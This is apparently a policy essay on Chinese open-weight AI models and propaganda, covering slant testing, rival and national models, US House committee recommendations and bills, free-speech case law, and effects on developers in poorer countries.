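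Testing suits a downloadable model in one respect, because its published weights never change. Monitors have to keep listening to a radio station, which broadcasts something new every day, but a good test of Qwen's original file remains valid for every unmodified copy, including those made before the test.

The main difficulty in testing is the number of modified copies. CAISI's first comparison used 190 questions. Asking all 170,000 models built on Qwen each question once, in one language, would produce more than 32 million replies. Most of those models have hardly any users, so a testing service could start with the few that large companies or governments rely on.

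Small differences in wording can also hide a slant from testers. NurAI, the Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced reply when Colville and colleagues asked about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When they typed "it's" instead of "its", it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. An audit that used only correct grammar would have missed this, and users often confuse the two spellings.

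### Competing supply

Western governments' most lasting answer to Soviet radio was to make their own programmes. The programmes gave tens of millions of people a second source of news, though nobody can say exactly how much it changed their views. They also cost a lot for decades, and a government can withdraw support quickly, as happened recently with VOA.

Applied to models, the same approach would mean helping American or European developers publish good ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the country needs more open-source AI to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Two months later, the chairmen of the House committees asked President Trump to give developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power and to tell agencies to use the resulting models. The Jerusalem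 Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling among the models already available.

In 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million of public money to open models for scientific research at the Allen Institute for AI, and Nvidia added support worth $77 million. That is useful for researchers but small beside the £358 million that the BBC World Service spends in a year. The project also aims to support science, not to provide a cheap model for call centres.

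A competing model can replace Chinese ones without anyone having to recall the files already downloaded. If it is better or cheaper, companies will switch when they next update their product, and DoorDash said it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately. But price and quality matter much more here than they did for radio. A Soviet listener could try the BBC for free and keep listening to Moscow as well, while a company usually picks one model for a job and has to pay to run it. A model that cost five times as much would mainly attract users who choose a model for its politics.

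National models are another option. Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025 and published both its weights and its training data, so outsiders can search the data for state media. Many other national models are built on Chinese ones. Colville and colleagues tested a model backed by Singapore's government and based on the Chinese model Qwen3, and found that it repeated propaganda in some languages but not others.

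China supports such projects too. Colville and colleagues report that Zetrix, the company behind NurAI, set up an AI cooperation centre in Malaysia with an enterprise of the Guangxi provincial government, which provided 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion). When they asked NurAI who owned an area that China, Malaysia and Indonesia all claim, its answer depended on the language of the question. A Malay-language product can therefore look like an alternative to Chinese AI even though China helps pay for it.

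Retraining an existing Chinese model would cost less than building a rival. Colville and colleagues suggest using the EU's AI Factories, which offer developers free computing power, to produce cleaned-up Chinese models for anyone to use. This would suit open weights, because one publicly funded version could serve thousands of companies. But each model would need testing after every later change. Colville and colleagues cite retrained models that became more censored again when developers compressed them to fit smaller machines.

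### The House report and the bills in Congress

The November 2026 report by the two House committees makes 12 recommendations under five headings:

- build an American alternative;
- know what is running;
- share threat information and strengthen defences;
- impose costs on "illicit extraction", meaning the copying of American models' abilities;
- set durable rules and work with allies.

According to Smalley, the committees want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from and regular evaluations of Chinese models. They also want an "AI bill of materials", which is a list of the models and other parts inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

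None of the five headings mentions propaganda or censorship. In their foreword, the chairmen warn that a model brings in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of its makers, but most of their argument is about economic dependence, copied technology and cyberattacks. Regular evaluations would probably do the most to expose slant, if they included political questions.

The chairmen's main precedent is equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about it in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models are worse because renamed copies are harder to trace than radio equipment. Once found, though, models are much easier to remove because there is no hardware to take down. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies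 Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, says the investigation also covered whether American policy leaves companies with only expensive American models or cheap Chinese ones, which is more a question of price than of security.

The table shows the furthest stage that each related measure is known to have reached.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Stage |
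|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | Bans DeepSeek's AI at the Defense Department | Law since December 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bars agencies from using models tied to China and other adversaries | Introduced |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Requires developers to disclose information about their models | Referred to committee, March 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Targets the copying of closed American models | Approved in committee, April 2026 |
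| Bill on the federal AI standards centre | Puts CAISI into law | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promotes American open models and assesses foreign ones | Approved in subcommittee, September 2026 |

The transparency bill might do little about Qwen. It exempts fully open-source models, according to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), but lawyers could argue about whether a company that publishes its weights but not its training data qualifies. The model theft bill is about "extracting key technical features" of American models, so it doesn't directly affect a Chinese model's answers about Taiwan.

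Bills approved in committee have rarely gone much further. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The defence act is a more likely route to passage. Drafts of the next one include provisions on AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to LawAI.

### The right to receive foreign ideas

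American law protects people who want to read foreign propaganda. In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back certain mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". Addressees got it only if they returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont, a publisher, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese state magazine. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because people would hesitate to tell officials that they wanted material the government had condemned.

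A ban on downloading Qwen would raise the same problem more severely, because Lamont could at least get the magazine by returning a card. A researcher who wants to study the model, or a reader who wants to know how Beijing sees the world, would have a good claim under this reasoning.

The case gives much less protection to hidden uses of a model. Lamont knew what the *Peking Review* was, but a guest who asks Airbnb's assistant about a refund hasn't chosen to hear from a Chinese model. The Supreme Court has also treated labels more leniently than obstacles to receiving material. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California politician wanted to show three Canadian films that the government had classed as "political propaganda" under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Court allowed the label because it didn't stop anyone from showing or watching the films. A government that decides not to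 buy a model for its own offices restricts private citizens even less.

Privacy gave the US government a safer argument against TikTok than propaganda did. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. The Court relied on the amount of data the app collected about Americans and did not decide whether fear of Chinese propaganda would have been enough to justify the law. A government couldn't easily use the privacy argument to ban local copies of a model, because those copies can run without sending any data abroad. It would have to rely on other security risks or openly defend a political ban.

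### Who pays, and who benefits?

Restrictions could hurt people in poorer countries more than they hurt Airbnb. CEPA mentions a chatbot for Ugandan languages that was built on Qwen. At late-2026 prices, an organisation in Kampala with $1,000 a month could buy about 227 million output tokens from GLM-5.2 or 20 million from Claude Fable 5. If American hosting sites had to remove Chinese models, a Ugandan developer, who has no vote in American elections, would lose a convenient source of them. The developer might then download them from Alibaba's own site, where nobody offers cleaned-up versions alongside the originals.

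Purchasing bans and disclosure rules avoid most of this, because they apply only in the country that adopts them. A cheap alternative would also help the developer in Kampala, but it can't replace a model that already works until someone builds it.

China calls the American measures protectionist. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), several Chinese experts argue that the investigation interferes with ordinary business decisions and will raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) accuses the Open-Source AI Leadership Act of "blatant double standards" because it promotes American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The article also cites a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that warned lawmakers against "premature restrictions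 on open models" and was signed by two dozen companies and groups. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it gains from their spread whichever country they come from.

One reply to Beijing's charge is that China restricts foreign AI far more tightly. It blocks ChatGPT, and its rules let regulators act against foreign services that don't comply with its content requirements. This makes Beijing a less credible critic, but the charge could still be true. Under the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the same department would promote American models and judge their Chinese competitors. If an independent body ran the tests and included American models, the results would be harder to dismiss as marketing.

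### Who decides what a good answer is?

Any official test for slant requires someone to define an unslanted answer. A test for Communist Party talking points could penalise a model for a true statement that the Party also makes. Developers seeking good results or government contracts might then train their models to avoid anything that sounds favourable to China. The American order against "woke AI" already shows a democratic government using its purchases to influence what models say.

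Other governments might go further with the same tools. Colville and colleagues asked a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5 about Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen. It gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it said the information was unreliable and the government denied any wrongdoing. A rule requiring models to avoid "foreign propaganda" could give such a government a respectable reason to remove the English answer too.

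American law contains a partial safeguard in Section 6602 of the 2026 defence act. AI Law Wiki describes its "viewpoint neutrality" provision as preventing the government from directing vendors to alter models because of their viewpoints. Officials can still publish a critical test or buy a different model, and companies may change their models in response to either without an order.

Governments can reduce the danger by testing models without setting a pass mark. They could publish the questions and the full replies, ask about their own record as well as Beijing's, and let outsiders repeat the tests. They could also score opinions about the Communist Party separately from checkable facts, such as the death toll in the Sichuan schools. A company choosing a model could then see what each model leaves out and decide whether that matters for a booking assistant or a history tutor.
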